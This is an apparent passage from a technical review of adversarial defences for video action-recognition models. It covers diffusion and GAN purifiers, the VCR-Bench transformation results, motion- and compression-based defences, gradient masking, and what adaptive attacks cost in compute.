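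An adaptive attacker can always use the grey-box perturbation, so a working adaptive attack should fool the defended model on at least as many clips as the grey-box attack did, give or take one or two if the purifier is random. The grey-box attack fooled the model on about six of 101 clips, but the adaptive attack fooled it on none. Quadrupling the perturbation budget should also have produced some errors, especially at 16/255, where viewers can notice the perturbation in many scenes.

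The grey-box attack and AutoAttack both found perturbations that work, so adversarial examples exist, and adaptive PGD's failure to find them doesn't show that the defence is robust. The most likely explanation is masked gradients. The gradient has to pass through the inversion, the adjustments at every step and the vote, which may leave the attacker without a useful direction.

Two parts of VideoPure's design could keep an attacker from getting a useful gradient. Its adjustments during denoising resemble the guidance in MimicDiffusion, so the attack code may have left out the same second derivatives. This is a guess, because Kassis and colleagues tested only image purifiers, though they expect video purifiers to have the same weaknesses. The vote over intermediate results, like a vote over several clips, also has no useful gradient, but an attacker can average the logits of those results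 and attack the average.

The AutoAttack result is the most informative of the three, but it comes from only 30 clips. The model classified 22 of them correctly, so the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is roughly 56% to 86%.

No later test seems to have settled the question. *FMVP* does not compare its purifier with VideoPure. Plinskiy and colleagues built VideoPure into VCR-Bench but left it out of their published defence results.

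A tester could check the gradients in a few minutes by fixing the random draws, moving the clip a tiny distance along the computed gradient, and running the defended model again. If the gradient is correct, the loss should rise by about the distance times the gradient's L2 norm. If the loss barely changes or falls, the problem is in the attack. The check should use the averaged logits instead of the vote.

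### A purifier that nobody attacked

Kinfu and Vidal combined adversarial training with 3D APE-GAN, a generator network that learns to turn attacked clips back into clean ones. During training, a second network tries to tell the generator's output from real video, which pushes the generator towards realistic results. They tested the generator with an ordinary classifier and with one trained together with it:

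| Model | Clean | PGD at 4/255 | PGD at 8/255 | PGD at 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 10.6% |
| 3D APE-GAN, ordinary classifier | 81.6% | 69.7% | 59.8% | 54.1% |
| 3D APE-GAN, trained together | 81.1% | 72.6% | 63.8% | 51.3% |

The generator appears to more than double robust accuracy at 8/255, but this compares a white-box result in the first row with grey-box results in the other two. Kinfu and Vidal mention that the generator serves as a preprocessing step and "is not being attacked", so the table can't show that it helps against an attacker who knows about it.

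An adaptive test of 3D APE-GAN would have been much easier than one of a diffusion purifier, because the generator is a single network and PGD could pass gradients through it directly, without BPDA. Its training equations already define the perturbation as the one that maximises the loss after the generator has processed the clip. Running the same attack on the test videos would have given the missing adaptive result.

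The generator helped less against flickering, which was not among the several attacks it was trained on. On 100 videos, flickering reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy to 42.3%, and adding the generator raised this only to 55.3%. Against one-frame-at-a-time saliency attacks, which were part of its training, the generator raised accuracy from zero to about 75%.

### Simple transformations in VCR-Bench

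VCR-Bench includes ten defences, most of them simple transformations, and the published table covers six. These results are averages over models on Kinetics-400, at a budget of 8/255:

| Defence | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Rotating the frames | 14.0% | 22.5% |
| Cropping and resizing | 9.2% | 16.1% |
| Flipping the frames | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| Temporal shuffling | 5.3% | 8.8% |
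| Gaussian blur | 5.2% | 9.5% |
| Median over neighbouring frames | 3.8% | 4.8% |

Rotation helped most, but it also reduced accuracy on clean videos from about 74% to 68% or 69%, judging by the published success rates. With the median filter, the models were slightly less accurate under attack than with no defence.

Plinskiy and colleagues report adaptive results when they can differentiate or approximate a defence, but their table doesn't mark which rows are adaptive. The 5.3% accuracy for temporal shuffling looks like an adaptive result, because Jiang and colleagues measured 84.1% for the same defence in a grey-box test and 5.9% with EOT. However, the two studies use different models and budgets, so the match could be partly a coincidence.

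### Defences based on motion and compression

*Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2022) uses the video's own motion to repair attacked clips. The Columbia University group found that attacks meant to change the predicted action also corrupt the model's estimate of optical flow. Moving each frame's pixels along the estimated flow gives a decent copy of the neighbouring frame in a clean video, but a distorted one in an attacked video. The defence adjusts the clip until the flow and the frames are consistent, then classifies the result. It needs neither adversarial training nor labels.

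The group reports that the defence remains effective on UCF-101 and HMDB-51 when the attacker knows about it. The strength of this evidence depends on how the attack handled the adjustment, which is itself an optimisation, so computing gradients through it again requires second derivatives. An attacker could also bypass the adjustment by adding a term to the loss that penalises inconsistency between flow and frames. If the attacked clip already looks consistent, the defence has little to correct.

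*Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing* (Song, Cong and colleagues, 2024) presents SecVid, a defence that converts the clip into a sparse code in which most entries are near zero, replaces each value in the code with the nearest one from a fixed set, and rebuilds the video. The replacement step has no useful derivative, so PGD would need BPDA there. The main tests use StyleFool and two other video attacks instead of PGD or CW. Song and colleagues also tested a patch attack aimed at SecVid's sparse code, but the results give little evidence about robustness within an L∞ budget.

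### What an adaptive test costs

Each step of an adaptive attack has to run the purifier as well as the classifier. On an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, *FMVP* reports purification times per video of 1.4 seconds for its own ten-step method, 3.6 seconds for DiffPure-DDIM and 35.9 seconds for DiffPure-DDPM. If a gradient takes three times as long as purification alone, one attack run on one clip takes roughly this long:

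| Purifier and attack | Gradient computations | Time per clip |
|---|---|---|
| FMVP, 50 iterations, 5 draws, gradients through 4 steps | 250 | 7 minutes |
| FMVP, 50 iterations, 5 draws, gradients through all 10 steps | 250 | 18 minutes |
| FMVP, 100 iterations, 128 draws, all 10 steps | 12,800 | 15 hours |
| DiffPure-DDPM, 50 iterations, 5 draws | 250 | 7.5 hours |

These estimates leave out restarts and the extra computation needed to save memory. They are consistent with the 10.3 hours per clip that Jiang and colleagues report for one AutoAttack component on VideoPure. At that rate, running this component alone would take about 13 days for their 30 clips and 43 days for all 101.

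Testers can save much of this time without weakening the attack. Grey-box PGD and BPDA are fast enough to run first, and the clips they break can be left out of the slower test. Testers can also stop attacking a clip at the first success, provided they then confirm the wrong label on new random draws. Kassis and colleagues purified many copies in parallel instead of one after another, which, combined with early stopping, made their attack up to 41 times faster.

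Running the purifier with fewer steps to reduce the attack's compute is riskier, because it changes the defence. When *ADBM* reduced the number of denoising steps in DiffPure, the DDPM version lost both clean accuracy and robustness, while the robustness of the DDIM version hardly changed. Recomputing one step at a time saves memory and still gives gradients for the full purifier. If time is limited, a thorough attack on 30 clips gives a robustness estimate with a wide margin of error, but a weak attack on 500 clips can give a precise estimate that is far too high.
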